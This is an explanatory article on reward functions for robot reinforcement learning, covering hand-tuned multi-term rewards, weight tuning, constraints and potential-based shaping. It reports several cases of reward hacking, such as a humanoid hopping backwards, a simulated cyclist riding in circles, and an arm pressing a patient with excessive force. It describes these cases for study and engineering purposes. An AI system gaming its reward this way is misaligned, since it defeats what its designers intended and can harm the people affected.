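# Handcrafted reward functions for robots and the alternatives to them

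## Reward functions and the problem of specifying a robot's task

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function gives the result at each moment a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, grasp and carry, mostly in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. Before training can start, someone has to write the reward function or supply data from which a computer can infer it.

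In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) observes that many researchers never have to specify a reward, because they work on standard benchmarks that already include one. Reward specification is unavoidable for anyone who wants a robot to do a new job, and Roy counts it among the main things that decide whether such a project succeeds.

### From movement to a number

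One of the 27 tasks in *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is to make a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands walk forward at 1 metre per second. Fifty times a second, the simulator sends the robot's controller the state, which is 151 numbers describing the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. The controller returns the action, which is 61 numbers giving the positions the joints should move to. The rule that leads from state to action is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. A run lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, but stops early if the robot's pelvis sinks to within 20 centimetres of the ground. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

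A reward function R gives every step of a trajectory a number. The return G is the sum of those numbers over the run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward one second away (50 steps) counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite for a robot that never stops, and it also limits how far into the future rewards have much effect on training. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many runs with slightly different starting poses.

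The instruction "walk at 1 metre per second" does not settle what R should be. Sferrazza and colleagues multiply four factors, each between 0 and 1: how high the head is, how upright the torso is, how little effort the motors make, and how fast the robot moves forward. The effort factor never drops below 0.8, so even maximum motor effort reduces the reward by at most a fifth. A fall ends the run, so the robot earns no further reward, but there is no separate penalty for falling. The speed factor reaches its maximum at 1 metre per second and stays there at higher speeds, although the stated objective is to keep close to 1 metre per second.

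*MoCapAct* (2022), a dataset for controlling simulated humanoids, includes a similar task with a different speed factor, which peaks at the target and falls off on both sides:

speed factor = exp(−((speed − target) / 0.75)²)

With a target of 1 metre per second, the speed factor in *MoCapAct* is 1 for a robot at the target speed, 0.64 at half that speed and 0.17 at twice that speed. *MoCapAct* multiplies this by a direction factor, which is zero for a robot that moves exactly backwards. The HumanoidBench formula would give the robot at double speed the full reward. Two groups of researchers started from nearly the same sentence, but only the HumanoidBench formula rewards running as fully as walking.

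### The reward and the task measure

People usually judge a finished robot by task measures, such as how often it falls, and seldom by its return. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports that its humanoid missed the commanded forward and sideways speeds by 0.46 metres per second (a root-mean-square error) and fell 21 times in 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) tested how well controllers on a physical robot followed commands and recovered from disturbances, and how much energy they used. Two teams that trained on different rewards cannot compare their returns, which are in different units, but they can compare how often their robots fell.

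Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the distinction formal. They separated the reward that drives learning from a "fitness function" F, by which an outsider scores the result, and called a reward optimal if the learner trained on it earns the most expected fitness. In the notation that robotics researchers now use, this is the reward design problem:

R_best = arg max over R of E[ F( A(R) ) ]

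Here A(R) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces by training on reward R in a given environment, F is that policy's score on the task measure, and E is the average over randomness in training and testing. The formula defines the best reward as the one, among all that could be written, whose trained policy has the highest average score on the task measure. Because the formula includes the learning algorithm, a reward that suits one algorithm or training budget may be a poor choice for another.

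A learner can achieve higher fitness when R differs from F, as Singh and colleagues showed with a small experiment. Their learner moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it was not hungry added one to its fitness. Water added nothing, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness each produced over 75,000 steps. Many of them beat the best reward built on fitness alone, and all of those that did included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. The best was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. With some other rewards, the learner was thirsty far less often but still ended with low fitness, because it earned too much reward for avoiding thirst.

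*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the opposite advice. It recommends making the return equal the main performance metric wherever possible, and keeping any hints about good behaviour in a separate term with a proof that it does no harm. A theorem on reward shaping describes one kind of hint that meets this condition. The two positions can both be right about the same robot, one early in its training and the other late. The learner on the grid had one short life in which to discover that water leads to food, and a hint saved it time. Knox and colleagues are worried about what happens when training is good enough to exploit the hint.

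F is also somebody's choice, so writing it down does not fully solve the problem of specifying the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, scores the HumanoidBench walking task by average forward speed, capped at 1 metre per second, so a robot that lurches along at that speed gets a perfect score.

### Why a good reward is hard to write

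Specifying a robot's task is hard partly because no sensor directly measures whether the robot walked well. A simulator can measure the height of the head, the speed of the torso and the torque in each knee, and the designer has to define "well" in terms of those. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of 67 policies that had learned to walk or crawl in HumanoidBench. Nine of the policies earned more than 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, though they had been trained on other rewards, written by language models. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards, which few people would call walking, and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The only two raters were also authors, but 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were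 the lowest possible.

A reward is *misspecified* if its best policy is not what the designer wanted. For example, a reward equal to forward speed is misspecified for the walking robot, because the best policy under it is to sprint. A misspecified reward can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the robot earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want, as it would if training settled on the backward hop. Hacking may not appear for a long time if the training is too weak to find a policy that exploits the flaw.

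The designer could instead reward only success, which is easy to check, by giving 1 if the robot has covered 20 metres after 20 seconds and is still upright, and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse* reward, one that arrives only at rare events. It is hard to game but nearly useless at the start of training. A robot controlled by a network with random weights falls over within moments, so every run scores 0 and the scores don't show which movements were slightly better than the others. Knox and colleagues describe the same difficulty in driving, where much of what makes a trip good or bad becomes known only at its end.

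A *dense* reward, such as the *MoCapAct* formula, gives a number at nearly every step, so a robot moving forward at 0.2 metres per second scores more than one moving at 0.1. Dense rewards help robots learn, but learning can still be difficult. Sferrazza and colleagues gave standard learning algorithms dense rewards and about 48 hours per task, and found that even walking took a large number of training steps to learn.

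To speed up learning further, designers add *heuristic terms*, which reward how the robot does the task rather than the result. One example is a bonus for lifting each foot 10 centimetres. Rewarding intermediate behaviour to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and published reward functions for walking robots use a lot of it. The foot bonus plays the same role as the thirst penalty on the grid. With a modest weight on the bonus, the robot learns to stop dragging its feet, but if the weight is too high, it may earn the most reward by marching on the spot.

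Even a designer who could measure everything that matters would have to combine it into a single number. A walking robot should keep its speed, avoid straining its motors or wearing out its gears, not alarm or jostle the people nearby, and never fall on them. For a car, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the vehicle. *RDA* (2026), which presents a system that automates reward design, describes the intrinsic difficulty as representing several, often competing, aims with one number.

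A reward that combines several aims needs a weight for each, and the effects of those weights are hard to see in the formula. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is the *MoCapAct* speed factor minus w times the energy used, and that walking at the target speed uses 10 units of energy while standing still uses none. Walking then earns 1 − 10w, while standing still earns 0.17 because the speed factor does not fall to zero. If w is 0.05, walking earns 0.50 and is the better choice. If w is 0.09, walking earns only 0.10 and the best policy is to stand still, even though the designer's aims have not changed.

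Some requirements should be specified as *constraints*, limits that the robot must keep to, such as a maximum torque at the knee, rather than as penalties that other rewards can outweigh. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an example from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, in which a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. The reward for the task includes terms for contact force, position and speed. One trained policy scored well on this reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A hard limit on force would have ruled out that policy regardless of its score on the other terms. Roy treats constrained optimisation, in which the designer states such limits directly, as one of several tools for specifying a task.

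Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Knox and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on AI safety, explain how this happens with rewards. Many heuristic terms reward something that correlates with good performance, as a steady head correlates with a good gait among ordinary walkers. The correlation holds across the behaviour that the designer has seen, but strong optimisation pushes the policy outside that range, where it gives up large amounts of real performance for a little more of the correlate. The robot with the steadiest head, for example, is one that barely moves. A reward that worked with an older learning algorithm may therefore fail with a better one.

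### Six answers and three disputes

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that conventional reward design starts again for each task, so the work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. Researchers hold six main views on how to respond. Some defend writing and tuning rewards by hand. Others would reward only results and put everything else into constraints. A third group infers the reward from demonstrations of the task, and a fourth learns it from people's judgements of which of two attempts is better. A fifth has the designer write a reward but treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. A sixth uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images, to write the reward or judge the robot's attempts. These groups disagree on three questions: whether testing catches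 the errors in hand-tuned rewards, whether demonstrations and comparisons contain enough information to determine a reward, and whether a learned reward still reflects the task once a robot has trained extensively to maximize it.

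## The case for writing and tuning rewards by hand

The usual way to give a walking robot a reward is to choose a set of measurable quantities, multiply each by a weight and add them up. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, call this manual reward shaping and write it as a sum:

r = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + …

Each r on the right is a term, such as speed error or motor torque, and each c is a weight that an engineer tunes. The case for this practice is that an engineer who can train a robot quickly, watch the result and revise the sum ends up with a robot that walks, even if the sum doesn't correctly define good walking.

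### A reward with 23 terms

*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) contains a typical long table of reward terms. Bohlinger and Peters were searching for better robot bodies in simulation and needed one walking reward for 50 robots (15 with four legs, 31 with two and 4 with six). Each robot has to follow a command that sets its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The reward terms fall into seven groups.

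| Group | What the designer wants | What the formula measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command tracking (2 terms) | The robot goes where the operator steers it | Gap between commanded and actual velocity, and between commanded and actual turning rate | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| Staying up (2) | No falls | Whether the run is still going | 0.05 each |
| Steady trunk (5) | A level, quiet ride | Vertical speed, jolts at the motion sensor, tilt, rate of tilt, distance from a nominal height | 0.0001 to 30 |
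| Posture (1) | A normal stance | Distance of the joints from a reference pose | 20 |
| Gait (4) | Proper steps, without shuffling, hopping or skidding | Time each foot spends in the air, whether both feet of a pair are off the ground, sliding speed of feet in contact, downward speed of feet | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Smoothness and effort (6) | Movement that real motors can follow, with little energy and wear | Joint speed, acceleration, torque and power, and changes in the policy's output from step to step | 0.000005 to 3.0 |
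| Safety limits (3) | No damage to the robot | Overshoot of joint-angle limits, joint speed above 90 per cent of the maximum, number of collisions between the robot's own parts | 2.0 to 40 |

Only the two tracking terms describe the task, while the ten terms for trunk, posture and gait are heuristics. The air-time term, for example, is meant to make the robot pick up its feet. If a foot lands after less than 0.4 seconds in the air (the threshold scales with the robot), the robot loses reward in proportion to the shortfall. This term does not penalize a foot that never lands, so other terms have to keep a four-legged robot from hobbling on three legs with the fourth held up.

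Within the effort group, the penalties on energy and wear reflect real expenses for the robot's owner, but the penalties on sudden changes in the policy's output exist largely because simulators allow motions that real motors cannot produce. Ha and colleagues report that when the reward encourages only forward movement, a common simulated humanoid often learns to vibrate its joints at high frequency and glide along.

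The safety terms replace constraints with penalties. Bohlinger and Peters average the joint terms over all the motor-driven joints. On a robot with 12 of them, such as the four-legged Unitree Go2, pushing one joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) past its limit lowers the reward by 40 × 0.1 / 12, or 0.33 per step. A single collision between two of the robot's own parts subtracts 2.0, which equals the whole reward for perfect speed. Carrying the trunk 10 centimetres below its nominal height subtracts 30 × 0.1², or 0.30. Under these weights, a 10-centimetre crouch and a joint 6 degrees past its limit are about equally bad, though few readers of the table would notice.

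### Speed against penalties

The main tracking term has the same bell shape as the speed factor in *MoCapAct*, but is narrower:

tracking reward = 2.0 × exp(−error² / 0.25)

Suppose the commanded speed is 1.0 metre per second. A robot earns 2.00 per step at that speed and 1.70 at 0.8 metres per second. If the faster gait needs more torque and sharper accelerations, and these add 0.35 in penalties, it is worth 2.00 − 0.35 = 1.65 against 1.70 for the slower gait. Training then favours the slower gait, even though it is below the commanded speed. If the engineer halves the penalty weights, the extra penalty falls to 0.175, the faster gait is worth 1.83, and training favours it instead.

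Halving the weights does not make the robot fully obedient, though. The bell curve is flat at its top, so falling 0.1 metres per second short of the command loses only 0.08, while the next 0.1 loses another 0.22. A penalty that grows with speed has no such flat spot. If it costs k for each extra metre per second, the best shortfall e is the one at which the two slopes match:

16e × exp(−4e²) = k

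In the example, k is 0.35 / 0.2, or 1.75, and the best speed is about 0.88 metres per second. Halving the penalty weights raises it to about 0.94, but any positive weight keeps it below 1.0. Any robot trained on this kind of reward will run a little slow if going faster increases the penalty, and the engineer either accepts the shortfall or adjusts the commands to compensate. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes the same compromise and avoids it by rewarding arrival at a target, which is closer to rewarding results.

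### Clipping the total and phasing in the penalties

Penalties cause a worse problem early in training, when the policy is close to random and the robot thrashes about. Suppose the total reward at each step is −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays up for the full 1,000 steps gets a return of almost −100, while one that falls after ten steps gets about −10, because a fall ends the run and no more penalties accrue. The best available policy is therefore to fall over at once, and the robot will learn to do so in training.

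Designers prevent this by not letting the total go below zero. In *Shape Your Body* the reward at each step is:

r = max( tracking + c × (alive bonus − penalties), 0 ) + c × alive bonus

Here c is a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 as training succeeds. Since no step can earn a negative reward, the robot gains nothing by ending the run early. The second alive bonus sits outside the clip so that, once c is above zero, a bad step on its feet still earns the robot slightly more than no step at all. Bohlinger and Peters also phase out the rule that ends a run when the trunk sinks below 80 per cent of its standing height. The threshold shrinks to zero as c grows, so a collapse no longer ends the run by the time the penalties reach full weight.

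Because the total reward is clipped at zero, penalties on a step have no further effect once they have reduced the total to zero. A robot that hits its own leg once and a robot that hits it five times can both score zero, apart from the alive bonus, so the reward does nothing to discourage the extra four blows. This is awkward when the penalties are meant to stand in for safety limits.

The coefficient c deals with a different failure. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot facing the full set of penalties may learn to ignore its command and stand still. This can happen because the bell curve gives little reward for early progress. With a command of 1.0 metre per second, standing still earns 0.04 per step and creeping forward at 0.1 metres per second earns 0.08. The robot's first clumsy steps gain only 0.04, and they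 can easily lose more than that in penalties for torque and jerkiness. The researchers therefore multiplied all the penalties by c, which starts at zero and climbs slowly to one. The robot first learns to follow the command in any way it can, and then learns to do it neatly.

The schedule can also depend on the robot's performance. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), the penalty coefficient goes up by 0.01 after a run in which the robot stays on its feet and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 metres per second, and down by 0.01 after any other run. The researchers report that phasing in the penalties made training less sensitive to the exact weights, which mattered because they were training 1,012 different robots with one formula.

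### The tuning loop

Engineers build a 23-term reward by trial and error. They start with a tracking term and a few penalties, train a policy, watch the robot move, identify what looks wrong, change a weight or add a term, and train again. Ha and colleagues list some standard fixes, such as penalising joint acceleration if the robot jitters, rewarding air time if it drags its feet, and penalising impact if it stomps.

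Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) describe tuning a reward by hand in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward had nine terms and did not prescribe a gait. The four-legged ANYmal always settled on a trot, but it often dragged a leg or carried its body unreasonably high or low. They adjusted the weights until these faults were gone and then ran the policy on the real robot. The same reward did not get Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk until they added a term for standing on a single foot.

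*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a robot to get over obstacles. With the bell-shaped tracking reward alone, the robot learned cautious behavior and never crossed. A common remedy is to reward the robot for reaching a position on the far side, but the designers could not do this because the robot had no odometry (a running estimate of its own position). Instead, they added a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed was within a band around the commanded speed.

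Engineers working through this loop separately can reach opposite reward terms. Bohlinger and Peters penalise steps in which the foot spends less than 0.4 seconds in the air, while Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, penalise steps in which it spends more than that. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, reward air time beyond half a second and deduct for anything shorter. Yu's humanoid and Bai's four-legged robot both walk in the real world. An air-time term is probably best understood as a correction for one robot with one set of other terms, rather than a general rule about walking.

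### Staged rewards for arms

A gripper must reach a cube before lifting it, so designers of manipulation tasks write a reward for each stage. *HANDFUL* (2026), which trains a robot hand, has a reach term equal to 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres between palm and block. This term is 0.24 at 20 centimetres, 0.76 at 5 centimetres and 1 at zero distance. The grasp term averages yes-or-no checks on whether certain distances are below a threshold, so it measures closeness rather than grip. The lift term grows as the block rises towards its goal. The robot passes a separate success test when the block is within 3 centimetres of the goal and still in its grasp.

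The weights have to make moving to the next stage more rewarding than staying in the current one. In the cube-lifting task of *FOCUS* (2026), reaching has a weight of 10, the grasp term 8, getting the cube 4 centimetres off the table 15, and bringing it to the goal 16. The robot keeps collecting the earlier rewards as it earns the later ones. A robot that hovers over the cube with its gripper closed can collect about 18 per step, and lifting the cube adds at least 15 more. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) increases its weights more steeply, from 2 for lining up the gripper to 100 for raising the object and 100 for releasing it at the goal.

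Robots can exploit staged rewards in more ways than a walking reward, so designers add conditions to close the loopholes they find or foresee. *CoorDex* (2026) trains a humanoid to pick up a bottle as it walks past. The robot earns the bonus for lifting only if its fingertips are on average within 10 centimetres of the bottle and at least two fingertip sensors, including the thumb's, register more than 1 newton. According to the paper, the contact condition is meant to stop the robot from exploiting the bonus without touching the object. The bonus stops growing at a height of 5 centimetres and shrinks when vertical speed is high, so a toss earns less than a steady lift. In *Support2Sim* (2026), closing the fingers earns reward only near the grasp point and with the object between them.

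### What hand-written rewards have achieved

The strongest argument for hand tuning is that it has produced robots that work. Yu and colleagues wrote 20 locomotion terms for a humanoid, the AgiBot X2, which climbs stairs outdoors, steps onto platforms up to 45 centimetres high and crosses gaps of 90 centimetres. Bai and colleagues used 14 terms for a Go2, then tested it with its knees locked, with 15-centimetre stilts on its legs, and with iron balls of 3 and 5 kilograms attached to its body. They report strong generalisation to these changes. In Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ten of the company's humanoids walk on the same network without individual adjustment, though the company provides only video and no count of falls. Hand-written rewards have also been used on wheeled robots. In *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), Orsula, Geist and colleagues used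 one to train a four-wheeled rover in simulation, and on real gravel their best policy followed a moving target with an average error of 2 to 4 centimetres.

Other parts of the training besides the hand-written terms contributed to these results. Yu and colleagues and Figure AI both add a reward for resembling recorded human movement, and Bai and colleagues attribute their robot's robustness to how they widened the range of simulated conditions during training. These cases support only the narrower conclusion that hand-written terms are good enough to be the main part of a system that walks in the real world.

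Faster training makes it more practical to tune rewards by hand, because testing each change requires a new training run. Before 2021, comparable policies for four-legged robots took between 12 and 120 hours to train. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics processor and cut this to under 4 minutes on flat ground and under 20 minutes on rough terrain. The resulting policy took the real ANYmal up and down stairs, although they limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second because the robot's map of the ground was worse than the simulated one. With 20-minute runs, an engineer can correct the reward some 24 times in a working day, compared with about once a week when each run takes 120 hours.

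Humanoids, which are harder to balance, have since caught up. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports a 15-minute training time for policies that transfer to real humanoids. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) cut training for humanoid walking on rough terrain to 46 seconds on four Nvidia H100 processors. They measured the time to reach a target tracking accuracy in simulation, so the figure excludes any testing on a robot. Even so, training a new policy now takes less time than watching it properly.

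Defenders also see the heuristics as stored engineering knowledge. An engineer who knows that a flat foot on the edge of a stair will slip can write that into the reward, whereas a robot rewarded only for reaching the top has to learn it by falling many times. Yu and colleagues tested such a term. It checks the height of the ground every 2.5 centimetres across a patch the size of the robot's sole, 22.5 by 10 centimetres, and computes what fraction of the sole would have nothing under it. A learned model predicts where a swinging foot will land, so the robot receives the signal while it can still move the foot. With this term, the robot had a success rate near 100 per cent in simulation, even on stairs that left its 22-centimetre foot only 3 centimetres to spare. Of the parts the researchers removed in turn, this term and its look-ahead made the largest difference. The researchers measured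 the share of runs in which the robot kept going for 20 seconds, not the reward, so the result isn't circular. The term helps the robot walk much as the thirst penalty helped Singh and colleagues' learner find food.

The knowledge stored in a reward is worth more if it carries over to the next robot. Walking rewards can carry over, so the objection by Liang and colleagues that conventional reward design starts again with every task is only partly true for walking. Rudin and colleagues moved their reward to an older ANYmal and to one carrying an arm without changing anything. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* used one set of 18 terms for all 1,012 of its generated robots, which had two, four or six legs, and changed four weights for the humanoids to improve the style of their gait. A single policy that learned from the resulting controllers then walked on a real Go2 and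 a real Unitree H1 humanoid. However, all of these robots were only walking. The table of walking rewards doesn't help an engineer who wants a robot hand to open a refrigerator, and the objection still holds for a robot that is supposed to do hundreds of different tasks.

Finally, people who tune rewards by hand do not have to trust the reward, because they can judge the trained robot by other measures before anyone uses it. *Support2Sim* keeps whichever version of the policy has the highest success rate and uses the return only to break ties. Its test for lifting is also deliberately harder than its reward for lifting. The reward's lift stage is set at 4 centimetres, while the test requires the object's lowest point to stay at least 5 centimetres up for a full second. Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 randomised trials on each kind of terrain. On this view, a misspecified reward is an ordinary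 bug that can be found in testing and fixed with more tuning. The argument depends on how good the tests are, and studies of how experts tune rewards give some reason for doubt.

### What practitioners concede

People who design rewards by hand openly acknowledge the method's weaknesses. Ha and colleagues write that there is no general set of rules for choosing the terms and that balancing task rewards against penalties is laborious. They can offer only common practices, such as using bounded functions like the bell curve to keep training stable.

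Tuning rewards by hand is laborious because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of weights. Trying just three values for each of 23 weights would mean testing about 94 billion combinations, which would take around 179,000 years at one minute each. With nine weights, there would be 19,683 combinations, which would take about two weeks. Instead of searching the whole space, engineers change what looks wrong and stop when the robot looks right, so the weights in a published table are the first set that worked and are unlikely to be the best. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* notes that humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms. It adds a term only where training needs one, partly because a short list makes it easy to sweep through the weights.

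Orsula and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rewards may bias a robot towards "preconceived solutions" and keep it from discovering better ones. Their benchmark supplies these rewards for tasks such as landing a spacecraft, digging up lunar soil and catching debris. Each reward combines bonuses for successive subgoals with penalties for things like jerky movement and wasted fuel. Despite the bonuses, all three learning algorithms they tried failed at two of the longest tasks, assembling a solar panel and catching debris with a moving spacecraft, though the algorithms could be at fault as easily as the rewards.

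Many robot buyers are paying for a preconceived solution. Figure AI rewards its humanoids for heel strikes and swinging arms because it wants them to move like people, and a more efficient but stranger gait would be a defect in that product. The bias does more harm when the goal is discovery. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters search for better robot bodies by estimating how much reward each would earn. Their reward penalises moments when both feet of a pair are off the ground, so a body that is ideal for hopping gets a low score however well it follows commands. They also report how much each new design reduces the error in speed, which includes none of the gait terms, but this measure can only be applied to bodies the search has already chosen.

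## The case for rewarding results and setting limits

Two standard textbooks advise against many of the terms in a typical walking reward. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* tells designers to base a performance measure on "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" rather than on how they think the machine should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* gives almost the same advice and adds that knowledge about effective behaviour belongs in the learner's initial policy or value estimates. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shortens the advice to a rule: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

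For the 23-term reward in *Shape Your Body*, the rule would keep the two terms for following commands and the penalties for energy and wear, which are real costs. It would drop the ten heuristics for trunk, posture and gait, and turn the safety penalties into limits. In practice, though, results are often too rare for a robot to learn from, and a learning algorithm that only maximises reward has no built-in way to enforce a limit.

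### How a heuristic stops working

A made-up example shows how optimisation breaks the link between a heuristic term and good performance. Suppose a robot walks better the higher it lifts its feet, up to 10 centimetres, and worse beyond that:

walking quality = 1 − ((x − 10) / 10)²

Here x is the lift in centimetres. A shuffling robot (x = 0) scores 0, and a robot that lifts its feet 10 centimetres scores 1. A designer who has only seen lifts between 0 and 10 centimetres, where more lift means better walking, might add a bonus of w for every centimetre. The gait with the highest total then has a lift of 10 + 50w centimetres. With w at 0.02, the lift is 11 centimetres and quality drops only to 0.99. With w at 0.1, the lift is 15 centimetres and quality is 0.75. With w at 0.2, the lift is 20 centimetres and quality is 0, the same as for shuffling.

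As training raises the robot's lift from 3 to 8 centimetres, the bonus and the walking quality rise together, so every test seems to confirm the reward. On a real robot, the designer doesn't know in advance at what height the two will stop rising together.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated humanoid learning to run in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. One of their heuristic terms rewarded an upright torso, but a runner leans into turns and rocks with each stride. So when they raised the weight on this term, the policy kept the robot's torso upright and did worse on the rest of the reward, which included following the commanded speed.

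A reward for progress can fail whatever its weight. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start, because it collected reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal.

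Knox gives a smaller version, a grid in which the learner should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. If each step towards the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0, the learner does best by stepping back and forth forever, since reaching the goal would end the run and stop the rewards. A reward of −1 per step until the goal avoids this problem because the return is then the negative of the time taken.

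### A bonus that loops cannot collect

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a general repair in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. On top of the task reward, the robot receives a bonus for every move from a state s to the next state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

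For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting (γ = 1), riding from 100 to 90 metres away earns −90 − (−100) = 10. Riding back earns −10, so a full circle of any size earns nothing.

With discounting, the bonuses over a run of T steps add up like this:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The Φ terms for every state between the first and the last cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the γᵀ term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount. The best policy under the task reward is therefore still the best with the bonus added, even if the designer chose Φ badly.

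If runs can end, Φ must also be zero at every terminal state. Suppose a robot starts 100 metres from its goal and a fall ends the run. If Φ remains minus the distance after a fall, a robot that falls 40 metres from the goal has collected 60 in bonuses, while one that falls 90 metres away has collected 10. The shaping then rewards the robot for lunging forward before it falls. Setting Φ to zero at the end adds 40 to the first robot's last step and 90 to the second's, so both collect 100. This added bonus gives the robot no reason to fall, because a robot that reaches the goal also collects 100.

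Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003, as Jeon and colleagues note, that a potential-based bonus is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how much return each action will bring. Sutton and Barto recommend putting a designer's knowledge in those initial estimates. The ideal potential would be the true expected return from each state, because the bonus for a single step would then show immediately whether the step was good. Knowing that function would leave little to learn, so in practice Φ is a rough guess.

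Knox warns that engineers often overlook the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies to a learner that stores a separate value for each state, but robots use neural networks that generalise from one state to another. Training also stops long before it reaches the best policy, so an engineer may learn little about the robot's final policy from a guarantee about the best one.

Jeon and colleagues tested the method under realistic conditions, on a model of the MIT Humanoid with ten moving leg joints. They compared three groups of policies, with ten training runs for each. All three groups used the same basic reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for effort and for straining the joints. The first group used only this reward. The second added three heuristics as ordinary reward terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 centimetres and well-aligned legs,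 and the third added the same heuristics as potentials. The potentials produced a slightly higher return slightly sooner, a gain that the researchers call marginal. Earlier studies had found large gains in learning speed, but mostly on grids and other small problems.

Potentials helped on the humanoid by making the reward easier to tune. The researchers varied the weight of each heuristic from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance depended heavily on the weight when the heuristics were ordinary reward terms, and much less when they were potentials. Potentials also had a weaker effect on the robot's posture. With the ordinary height term, the robot ran at an average height of 59.6 centimetres, almost exactly what the designers had asked for. With the potential, it ran at 63.9 centimetres, which presumably suited it better.

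To get these results, the researchers had to depart from the theorem. Under the exact formula with γ at 0.99, a robot that holds a perfect posture (Φ = 1) loses 0.01 at every step. They found that discounting the potentials made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the bonus while the learning algorithm kept discounting at 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the exact guarantee. With these two different factors, the bonus acts as an ordinary reward for Φ at 1 per cent of its weight, which helps explain why the departure did little harm.

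### Training on success alone

The simplest way to follow the maxim is to use a sparse reward, given only for success, but an untrained robot hardly ever receives one. Suppose a task takes five movements in the right order, and a robot moving at random gets each one right a tenth of the time. On average, one run in 100,000 will succeed. At ten seconds a run, a real robot would typically take more than eleven days to receive its first reward.

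In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) trained policies in simulation on 29 tasks from two benchmarks, using either the task reward alone (success for manipulation, progress for locomotion) or the benchmarks' hand-written heuristics. The policies trained on the task reward alone generally did worse, even on the task reward itself.

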